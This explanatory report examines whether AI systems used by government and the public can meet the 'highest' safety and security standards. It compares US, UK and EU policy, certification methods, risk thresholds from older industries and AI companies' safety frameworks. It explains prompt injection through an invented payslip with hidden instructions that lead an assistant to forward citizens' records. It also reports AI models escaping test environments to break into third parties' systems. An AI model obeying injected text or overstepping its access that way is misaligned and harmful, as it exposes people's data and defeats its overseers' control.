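# Can AI used by the public and government meet the highest safety and security standards?

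## What the goal says and what a certificate would have to show

A standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of requirements against which someone can check an AI model, a product that uses it, or the organisation that makes it. Aircraft and medical devices have had such standards for decades, but standards for AI are more recent. Government agencies now use the same kind of general-purpose models as the public. These models read documents, look things up and act on other computers, and governments have begun to state how safe and secure they want these systems to be.

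Conformity assessment means checking a system against a standard, and either the maker or an outsider can do it. Certification is a narrower term for when an independent body formally states that the system meets the standard. An official deciding whether a particular system may go into service needs to know what the government has asked for and what a certificate would have to show to settle the matter.

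### The wording of the goal

The official texts of 2026 contain plenty of strong words, but the words attach to different things and rarely to a standard.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, promises work with industry to deploy "the best and most secure technology" against threats to the country. It does not use the words "highest standards". The order binds federal agencies, which a president can direct, but not the companies that make the models. Its framework for showing models to the government before release is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no licensing requirement. It creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court, so a citizen harmed by a government chatbot could not sue on the basis of the phrase "most secure".

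A national security memorandum from the same month is worded more modestly. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it tells the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the director of the National Security Agency to develop "baseline", or minimum, AI security practices, and it calls for common methods of testing high-security AI systems.

A statement from June 2025 comes closer to naming a standard. When the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the secretary promised in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that commercial systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". The statement does not name those standards, and as a press release it has no legal force. The centre has since changed its name again. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology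 (NIST), lists its tasks on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers. The centre's tests for national security risk concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Since an order of 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has written "super intelligence" (SI) where it used to write "AI", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that SI keeps, for now, the definition of AI that US law already had, so the term is not limited to futuristic machines.

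On the same day, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checking. The company runs its own controls on what a model can do and on its alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend. An internal team checks those controls, an independent outsider audits them, and a board committee oversees everyone. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set "standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* quotes this commitment and calls it an overlooked concession by Trump. The commitment is to improve safety, without specifying a level that the systems must reach. Trump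 called the accord morally binding, but it adds no regulatory requirement.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force of four senior officials. It "will protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October. That started a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules.

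Britain's counterpart is a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave on 12 October 2026. He called the safety of the British public "a non-negotiable priority" and added, "We will legislate wherever necessary." This political commitment binds nobody until Parliament acts on it. The European Union has gone further by putting its aim into binding law. The first article of its AI Act of 2024 sets the aim as a high, rather than the highest, level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

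The word "highest" does appear in President Biden's 2023 AI order, available on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service. In it, the administration placed "the highest urgency" on governing AI safely and responsibly, which is a promise about priority, not about the level a system must reach. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A definite level may exist in a document that the public cannot read. The White House has a framework for vetting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before their release. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nobody outside that group can check a system against the framework or tell whether someone else has done so properly.

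### Four meanings of "highest"

An official who takes "the highest standards" as the goal therefore has to define the phrase, and the definition determines who passes. From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a benefits agency runs an AI assistant that handles 100,000 cases a day. The assistant reads the payslips, letters and medical notes that citizens upload, looks up their records and sends email. Once in every million cases, it sends one citizen's record to another citizen.

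If "highest" means the best current practice, the assistant meets the standard as long as no comparable assistant does better. This is the natural reading of "the best and most secure technology" and of the "best practices" in the accord. The standard rises as the field improves, but if every comparable assistant is bad at something, the assistant can be bad at it too and still meet the standard.

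If "highest" means the top grade of an existing scale, the agency has to choose a scale. The US government, for example, classifies its information systems as low, moderate or high impact according to the damage a breach would do, and requires more controls at each level. On that scale, the assistant passes once the agency has shown that the controls for high-impact systems are in place. The misdirected records count against it only if one of those controls covers them, and whoever wrote the scale may not have considered programs that write their own email.

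A numerical limit on harm is a blunter test. A failure rate of one in a million easily meets a limit of one in 100,000 but is ten times too high for a limit of one in ten million. The result therefore depends on the limit, which someone has to choose and defend.

In its strictest sense, the goal means no unacceptable failures at all, and the assistant will not meet it for long. At 100,000 cases a day, a failure rate of one in a million means one failure every ten days on average. The chance of no failures in the first thirty days is about 5 percent.

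Narayan's "non-negotiable" suggests a goal of zero incidents, but the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force seem to have something else in mind. In an October message quoted by Stan, they told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". These all concern how a company behaves after an incident, so the leaders assume that incidents will happen.

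Best practice and top grades are easier to promise than a numerical limit on harm, because they describe effort, which a vendor can document. But citizens need a number, even if it is zero, to know how much harm the agency is asking them to accept.

### Safety without security, and the reverse

The official texts often pair "safety" with "security", but the terms mean different things. A system is safe if its own behaviour or failures don't cause unacceptable harm, and secure if it resists people or programs that deliberately try to misuse, steal or subvert it.

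The benefits assistant could be safe or secure without being both. It might handle honest documents for a year without a serious error, until a fraudster uploads a payslip with instructions hidden in white text on a white background, and the assistant follows them and forwards the last ten records it opened. Hiding instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. The assistant would have been safe in ordinary use all year, but never secure. Alternatively, the agency might secure the system against every attacker, but the assistant could still misread a pension of 1,200 a year as 1,200 a month and stop someone's payments, leaving a household with no money for food.

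Safety and security also call for different evidence. A tester can estimate safety in ordinary use by drawing a fair sample of ordinary cases and counting the failures, provided that next month's cases resemble this month's. But an attacker picks the cases most likely to cause a failure. If one document in a billion fools the assistant, the attacker looks for that document and sends it a thousand times, so a low failure rate on ordinary mail is weak evidence of security.

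The June order is almost entirely about security. It requires better defence of government networks and a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, but does not deal with harms such as a wrong decision about a pension. The accord is harder to classify because its signatories should prevent, among other things, a model from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links that clause to recent disclosures, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into third parties' systems without authorisation. These were safety failures for Anthropic, whose own models misbehaved, and security breaches for the owners of the systems. An agency that gives an assistant email and access to records could see its own assistant misbehave in this way or have its own systems breached.

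What counts as harm also depends on who draws up the list. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicts that the companies, if left alone, would measure whether AI can develop itself automatically, how capable it is in cyber, biological and chemical work, and how controllable it is. He expects national security officials to care more about models that produce classified insights, and civil society groups about leaks of personal information. The civil society list would cover a medical record that the benefits agency's assistant sent to the wrong person. None of the lists covers a wrongly stopped payment, which is probably the most common serious harm such an assistant could do.

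### What a certificate asserts

Narayan began the October speech with Britain's early factory laws, which achieved little because the state had no way to enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. But inspectors need something definite to inspect, and "this AI is safe" is too vague to disprove. A usable certificate names the system, the conditions of use, the requirement, the evidence and the degree of confidence. A certificate for the benefits assistant might look like this (every entry is invented):

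| Part of the certificate | Entry for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|
| System and version | Model version 4.1 with the agency's instructions to it, its document reader, record lookup, email tool and filters, as they stood on 1 March |
| Operational domain | Benefit claims in English or Spanish, typed or clearly scanned, from citizens logged in to the agency's site |
| Requirement | Fewer than one record sent to the wrong person per 100,000 cases; no such disclosure in a set exercise by hired attackers |
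| Evidence | 300,000 realistic test cases and six weeks of attacks, with no wrongful disclosure in either |
| Confidence | 95 percent for the failure rate; no figure for the attacks |

The first entry is long because the model is only one part of the system. Without the email tool, the same model can no longer send anyone's record anywhere. The version matters as much, because a finding about one release does not carry over to the next. CAISSI's published assessments cover particular releases, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

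The operational domain is the stated range of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds. A handwritten letter in Polish falls outside this domain. The assistant may handle such a letter correctly, but the certificate does not cover it, so the agency has to send such letters to a human or extend the tests.

Under "requirement", a certifier can vouch for a product or for the organisation behind it, and buyers easily confuse the two. The accord's outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. A clean report on the company would be useful, but the benefits agency still would not know how often its assistant sends a record to the wrong place.

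The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were one in 100,000 or worse, a test run this clean would turn up at most one time in twenty. This holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones. The 300,000 test cases equal only three days of the agency's work, and at that volume an assistant just inside the certified limit could still send nearly one record a day to a stranger.

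### How a learned model differs from written software

Certifiers have long handled software, and much of their method depends on people having written it. In an older benefits program, for example, the pension rule is a few lines of code, and an inspector can compare them with the regulation line by line.

The assistant's developer trained it using an automatic procedure that adjusted billions of numbers, the model weights, until the model's answers scored well on the training material. Whatever the model has learned of the pension rule is spread across those weights along with everything else. The inspector therefore has no line of code to compare with the regulation and has to rely mostly on watching what the model does.

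Testing the assistant by watching what it does is also harder. The old program takes a dozen fields and rejects a word typed into the income box, so a tester can work through the kinds of input it accepts. The assistant accepts anything a citizen can photograph. It may also answer the same letter differently on different days, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks among the likely ones by chance. A tester therefore has to repeat the same test many times to estimate how often the assistant passes it.

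The first line of the certificate stops being true each time the vendor updates the model, which happens often, sometimes several times a year. When programmers change one rule in the old program, they can retest that rule and whatever depends on it. But further training can shift weights throughout the model, so a fix for pension letters may also change how it reads medical notes, and there is no list of changes from which to work out what needs retesting.

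The agency can make part of the system easier to check by putting conventional software around the model. If the email tool accepts only the address on the citizen's file, an inspector can verify that rule with conventional methods, and the white text in the payslip can no longer cause ten records to be sent to an address the fraudster chose. But the model still writes the message, so an email to the correct address can contain another person's medical notes.

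## Choosing the level that counts as highest

The invented certificate for the benefits assistant allowed fewer than one misdirected record per 100,000 cases, but nothing justified that limit. People in older safety-critical fields have had to justify theirs, so an official who wants the "highest" level might start with those fields' top grades.

### The top grades in older fields

The best-known figure comes from aviation, where regulators in Europe and the United States classify the possible failures of an airliner's systems by their worst effect. A "catastrophic" failure would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The designer has to show that each such failure will happen, on average, less than about once in a billion flight hours. For "hazardous" failures, which might kill a few people, the limit is once in ten million flight hours.

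The European guidance on this rule, AMC 25.1309, derives the one-in-a-billion limit from past accidents. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per ten million hours for all system faults together. They then made a rough guess that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

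Aircraft software has a separate scale of five levels, set out in the industry standard DO-178C. Level A applies to software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. Level A has 71 objectives, including tracing the code back to written requirements and testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. None of the objectives sets a failure rate, and DO-178C warns engineers not to infer one from the level.

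IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, combines both approaches in its four safety integrity levels. At level 4, the highest, a continuous safety function must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A function needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed. Engineers calculate these figures largely from the known failure rates of hardware parts. For software, they follow tables of recommended techniques, which become more demanding at higher levels. One table in the 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above.

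In computer security, the Common Criteria grade products from EAL1 to EAL7. For EAL7, the developer has to describe the design mathematically and prove that it has the stated security properties. Few products reach EAL7, and those that do tend to be very simple, such as the Fort Fox data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. An EAL7 certificate does not measure how likely a break-in is.

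### Why careful development does not give a failure rate

Careful development reduces the number of mistakes left in a program, but the failure rate also depends on how often real cases trigger the remaining ones. Suppose two benefits programs have passed through the same Level A process and each still contains one mistake. One program fails for claimants born on 29 February, roughly one person in 1,500. The other fails for claimants without a middle name, who are far more common, so its failure rate is much higher even though both programs have the same grade.

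Careful developers can also build unsafe software if the specification is wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its specification required, but the specification allowed one faulty sensor to make the software push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

Regulators still rely on rigour because nobody can test software for a billion hours before the first flight, and because software developed this way has a good record in service. The assistant's developer cannot rely on that record, because the code that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same arithmetic with different weights. Processing a few ordinary letters executes nearly all of it, so a tester could cover almost all of the code in an afternoon and learn very little about how the model reads a pension statement.

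### Deciding how much harm to tolerate

The simplest way to justify a limit on failures is to multiply their severity by their likelihood. Suppose the agency handles 36.5 million cases a year and values the harm from a misdirected record at $10,000 and the harm from a wrongly stopped payment at $2,000 (both dollar figures are invented). One misdirected record per million cases would cost $365,000 a year, while one wrongly stopped payment per 100,000 cases would cost $730,000. The stopped payments therefore deserve more attention, even though each does a fifth as much harm as a misdirected record.

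Multiplication does not show whether harm happens all at once or is spread out, however. A fault that leaks 365 records in one afternoon every ten years exposes the same average number of records as 36.5 single-record leaks a year, but the public would probably see it as a much worse failure. For this reason, Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets a separate limit for large accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

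The same document explains the British principle that operators must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The regulator normally considers a risk to a member of the public intolerable if the chance of death is above one in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

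The benefits agency could apply the same reasoning to its leaks. At one leak per million cases, a precaution that stops nine leaks in ten would prevent about 33 a year, a benefit worth about $330,000. If an address filter can do this for $400,000 a year, the agency should buy it, because a cost slightly above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. Paying clerks a dollar to check each case would cost $36.5 million a year, over a hundred times the benefit, so the agency could reasonably refuse. The tolerable level is not permanent, since a cheaper filter next year would lower it again.

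Another option is to compare the new system with the one it replaces. French railway engineers have a rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. If the agency's clerks misaddress one letter in 20,000, then at the assistant's volume they would send five records a day to strangers. An assistant that misdirected one record in a million would be fifty times better. But an agency with careless clerks would set itself an easy target. The comparison also leaves out the risk that one bad update could misdirect thousands of records before anyone noticed, because every copy of the assistant has the same weakness, while clerks make different mistakes.

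### The scales AI companies use

The leading AI companies have also published scales, but theirs rank models by how much harm they could do. The companies promise stronger safeguards at higher levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, also covers only catastrophic risks. The table summarizes their thresholds.

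| Company and threshold | What the model can do | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat, well beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed | Put High-standard protections against misuse in place before release, with High-standard security |
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | The same, plus protections against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
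| OpenAI: High, AI self-improvement | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Apply High-standard security |
| OpenAI: Critical, in any of the three areas | For example, attack many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws without human help | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filter conversations, control access, reward outsiders who find weaknesses and secure the model |
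| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend at least the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
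| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, test alignment, research stronger security and publish an externally reviewed report |

In 2026, an OpenAI model reached Critical, the top level of the company's scale. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence in August that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity, and promised a revision of the company's framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating under the 2025 thresholds and said the company believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI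 released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

"Sufficiently" is OpenAI's own judgment. The evidence included jailbreak tests, in which testers try to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been too low. No one can convert the remaining 8.5 percent into a rate of harm in ordinary use, because the requests were deliberate attacks and OpenAI has further filters behind the model's refusals.

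Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. Its original policy specified the safeguards for each level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them if other companies do not, because less careful companies would set the pace if a careful one stopped. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

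Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that, of twelve companies' frameworks, only Google's covered all four of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google had tied its levels to degrees of protection against theft of the model, but for misuse it only listed safeguards that it "may include".

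Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" and a stricter security standard called level 2+. The tracked levels sit below the critical ones for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the changes an improvement but criticises the framework's continued reliance on Google's internal judgment. Google now uses both kinds of level, for instance in the weapons assessment in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

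Several of these thresholds use the comparison method. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to what the tools available in 2021 could provide, and Anthropic compares a model's help with new weapons to a world with only the best models of 2023. These baselines show how much danger a model adds, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

### How the frameworks score, and the missing number

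In a study at the organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues examined what the frameworks commit companies to do. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion and marked down vague promises such as "we may consider".

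Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and OpenAI came second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also added up the best score on each criterion and found that a company matching its rivals' best promises would get only 54 percent on the scale, which was derived from older industries. This total measures "highest" in the sense of best current practice.

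The scores are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was well designed. They call their standard aspirational. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the rewrite.

Risk analysis was the weakest group, where even the combined best practices scored only 39 percent. No company expressed the risk it would accept as severity multiplied by probability, and those that used numbers gave only one of the two. xAI, for example, wrote of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but didn't say what probability of such an event would be unacceptable. No company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below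 1 percent, the example Stelling and colleagues suggest.

Anthropic's rewritten policy has not filled the gap. When introducing it, Anthropic (2026) said that its regular risk reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words rather than numbers. One is that a severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely".

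So none of these company scales gives an agency a tolerable failure rate. That is defensible for catastrophes, because nobody has a record of AI-caused pandemics from which to estimate a rate, and a made-up probability could look more scientific than an honest "very unlikely". But the benefits assistant's failures, such as misdirected records and stopped payments, happen often enough to estimate a rate. They are also far too small to appear on a scale that begins with thousands of casualties, so the agency has to set its own limit for them.

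### From a rate to a number of people

A limit means little to the public until someone multiplies it by the number of cases. For the assistant, with 100,000 cases a day, the results are:

| Harmful errors | Expected per day | Expected per year | Chance of a year without any |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 cases | 1 | 365 | Practically none |
| One per million cases | 0.1, or one every ten days | 36.5 | Practically none |
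| One per billion cases | 0.0001 | 0.0365, or one every 27 years | 96 percent |

The last column assumes that errors happen independently of one another. A faulty update would break that assumption and produce many errors at once.

The same error rate produces more errors when a system handles more requests. A public chatbot that answers a billion requests a day, with one harmful error per billion, makes one harmful error every day. The agency also has to add up the rates for different kinds of harm. If it allows one error per million cases for each of ten kinds, it allows one per 100,000 in total.

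Rates per request and per case also differ. To handle a single claim, the assistant might send the model 20 requests to read each document, look up records and draft the reply. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance for the whole case is about one in 50,000. A vendor could truthfully advertise the per-request rate to an agency that needs the per-case rate.

Comparing the assistant with industrial equipment also requires care. An emergency shutdown system that fails one in every 20,000 times it is needed earns the top grade under IEC 61508, provided the plant needs it no more than once a year. An assistant that failed in the same proportion of cases would harm five people a day.

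To convert a rate per case into a rate per hour, the agency multiplies by the number of cases per hour. The assistant handles about 4,170 cases an hour around the clock. An error rate of one per billion cases would therefore mean about four errors per million hours of service, some 4,000 times the aviation limit of one per billion hours. But aviation regulators count the hours of each aircraft, not of the whole fleet. If a case takes five minutes, about 350 copies of the assistant are running at any moment, so each hour of service contains about 350 hours of running time. The assistant's error rate per hour of running time is only about 12 times the aviation limit.

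In a contract, "one in a billion" could therefore mean one error every 27 years if the unit is a case, every 330 years if it is an hour of a single copy's work, or every 114,000 years if it is an hour of the whole service. An hour of a single copy's work is the closest match to a flight hour, but the aviation limit applies to crashes that kill many people, while the agency's would apply to a letter sent to the wrong address.

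## How safety and security standards for AI are set

The benefits agency has to choose its own limit for misdirected records, but it would rather not write the rest of its requirements from scratch. Its vendor has other customers, so it would also prefer a document that many buyers accept. In late 2026, they could use four kinds of documents.

| Kind of text | Who writes the requirements | Who has to agree | What the public can read | Force |
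|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | Experts from national standards bodies | The national bodies, by vote | The finished text, usually for a fee | Voluntary, though some standards count as evidence of compliance with EU law |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts chosen by the European Commission's AI Office | The Commission and EU member states, then each company that signs | The whole code, free | Voluntary, but the duties it explains are law |
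| US government test | Security agencies, working with developers | Each developer that takes part | The order behind the test, but not the test or its rules | Officially voluntary |
| White House accord | Each company, for its own controls | The president and six companies | The accord, but not necessarily the controls | Moral |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what it checks

The best-known formal standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Their standards begin as a proposal, usually from a national standards body. Countries that choose to participate send experts, many of whom work for companies that will later use the standard. The experts write drafts and answer comments until the text is ready, and then each country has one vote. A draft passes if at least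 two-thirds of the participating countries support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation, not to any particular AI system. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and choose suitable controls. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. It must audit itself regularly and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier can then read the records, interview staff and issue a certificate.

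Suppose the assistant's vendor decides that one misdirected record per 10,000 cases is acceptable. It writes down its reasons, runs a test, finds one error per 12,000 cases and has its managers review the result. An auditor could reasonably pass the vendor because it has a criterion, a test and a review. At 100,000 cases a day, the assistant would send about eight records a day to strangers. A second vendor, whose assistant makes one error in ten million cases, could fail the same audit because it never assessed the assistant's effects on citizens.

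The certificate still has some value, because someone at the first vendor is responsible for noticing those eight records and acting on them. A careless company might not count them. But a buyer who judges the product by the certificate will be misled. Anthropic, for instance, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but an agency could not use it to work out how often a Claude model sends an email to the wrong person.

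### How a European standard gets legal force

The European Union gives voluntary standards legal weight through its AI Act. The Act sets requirements in general terms, such as that a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission then asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out what such words mean in practice. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on them.

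According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard becomes a harmonised standard only after the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A harmonised standard gives a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators have to assume that a vendor who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A regulator who disagrees has to show what is wrong. A vendor may ignore the standard, but then has to persuade the regulator by other means.

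If the benefits agency were in the EU, its assistant would probably count as high-risk, because the Act lists AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The vendor would therefore have a strong reason to follow harmonised standards if they existed.

Most of the standards that the European Commission requested for the EU's AI Act do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed it. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. The first standard to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC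 adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect on 14 October, which was 41 months after the Commission's request.

EN 18286 changes fairly little for the benefits agency, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything". The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, with procedures for governance, documentation and control of the system throughout its life. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns the organisation. A vendor that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for procedures, but not those for the assistant's accuracy or cybersecurity, because the standards for those requirements are still in preparation.

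A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then a formal vote as a further safeguard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that saves time by letting the committee skip the vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If a hospital pointed out during the enquiry that a required test misses a dangerous kind of error, the standard could therefore still be published with the flawed test. Vendors who used that test could still benefit from the presumption of conformity once the Commission had listed the standard.

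Outsiders also find it hard to monitor the people who write these standards. A complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21, then took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters more than it would for an ordinary industry standard because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. If vendors dominated the committee, they would be helping to write the law on their own products.

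The missing standards also delayed the law. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the benefits assistant, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation gives two main reasons: standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

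The delay is defensible, since without it companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant and spend money based on that guess. But it also gives standards bodies an odd kind of power. JTC 21, which nobody elected, finished late and so helped delay by sixteen months protections that the European Parliament had voted for.

A vendor that lawfully sells a system before the new dates can keep selling it without meeting the new rules, as long as its design does not change significantly. Vendors update AI models several times a year, so they and the regulators will probably argue about which updates count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

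### The EU code and the "state of the art"

The benefits assistant runs on a general-purpose model, and the AI Act has separate rules for the companies that develop such models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms on the scale of a whole society. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission has not yet asked anyone to write harmonised standards for these duties and relies on a code of practice instead.

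Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with comments from more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission and the member states then judged it adequate, so companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them. Most leading developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

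That chapter contains ten commitments, which add up to a procedure:

1. The company writes a framework setting out how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept.
2. For each model, it identifies the risks, which must include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model, compares the results with the levels it chose in advance, and leaves a margin for error.
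4. It adds protections against misuse and against theft of the model, and releases the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model and, after release, reports serious incidents.

The company still chooses the level of acceptable risk, as it does in its own safety framework. The code limits this choice by requiring important parts of the work, such as the framework and the tests, to be "state of the art". In the code, this means the forefront of research, a stricter standard than best practice, which covers the methods that developers and other experts generally accept as best.

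Suppose three developers test their models' resistance to jailbreaks with the same list of 1,000 prompts. All three would meet a best-practice test, because none of them does better than the others. Then a university group publishes an automatic attacker that jailbreaks all three models within an hour. Under the code, the Commission could tell all three developers that their testing is out of date, even though no competitor's testing is better. The code therefore avoids the main weakness of defining "highest" as the best current practice. However, a developer cannot know in advance whether the Commission will regard a particular paper as the new forefront or as having little practical importance.

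Even the less technical commitments need interpretation. Commitment 8 requires a company to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to give the people in them enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals only with how to interpret this commitment and includes a checklist for companies.

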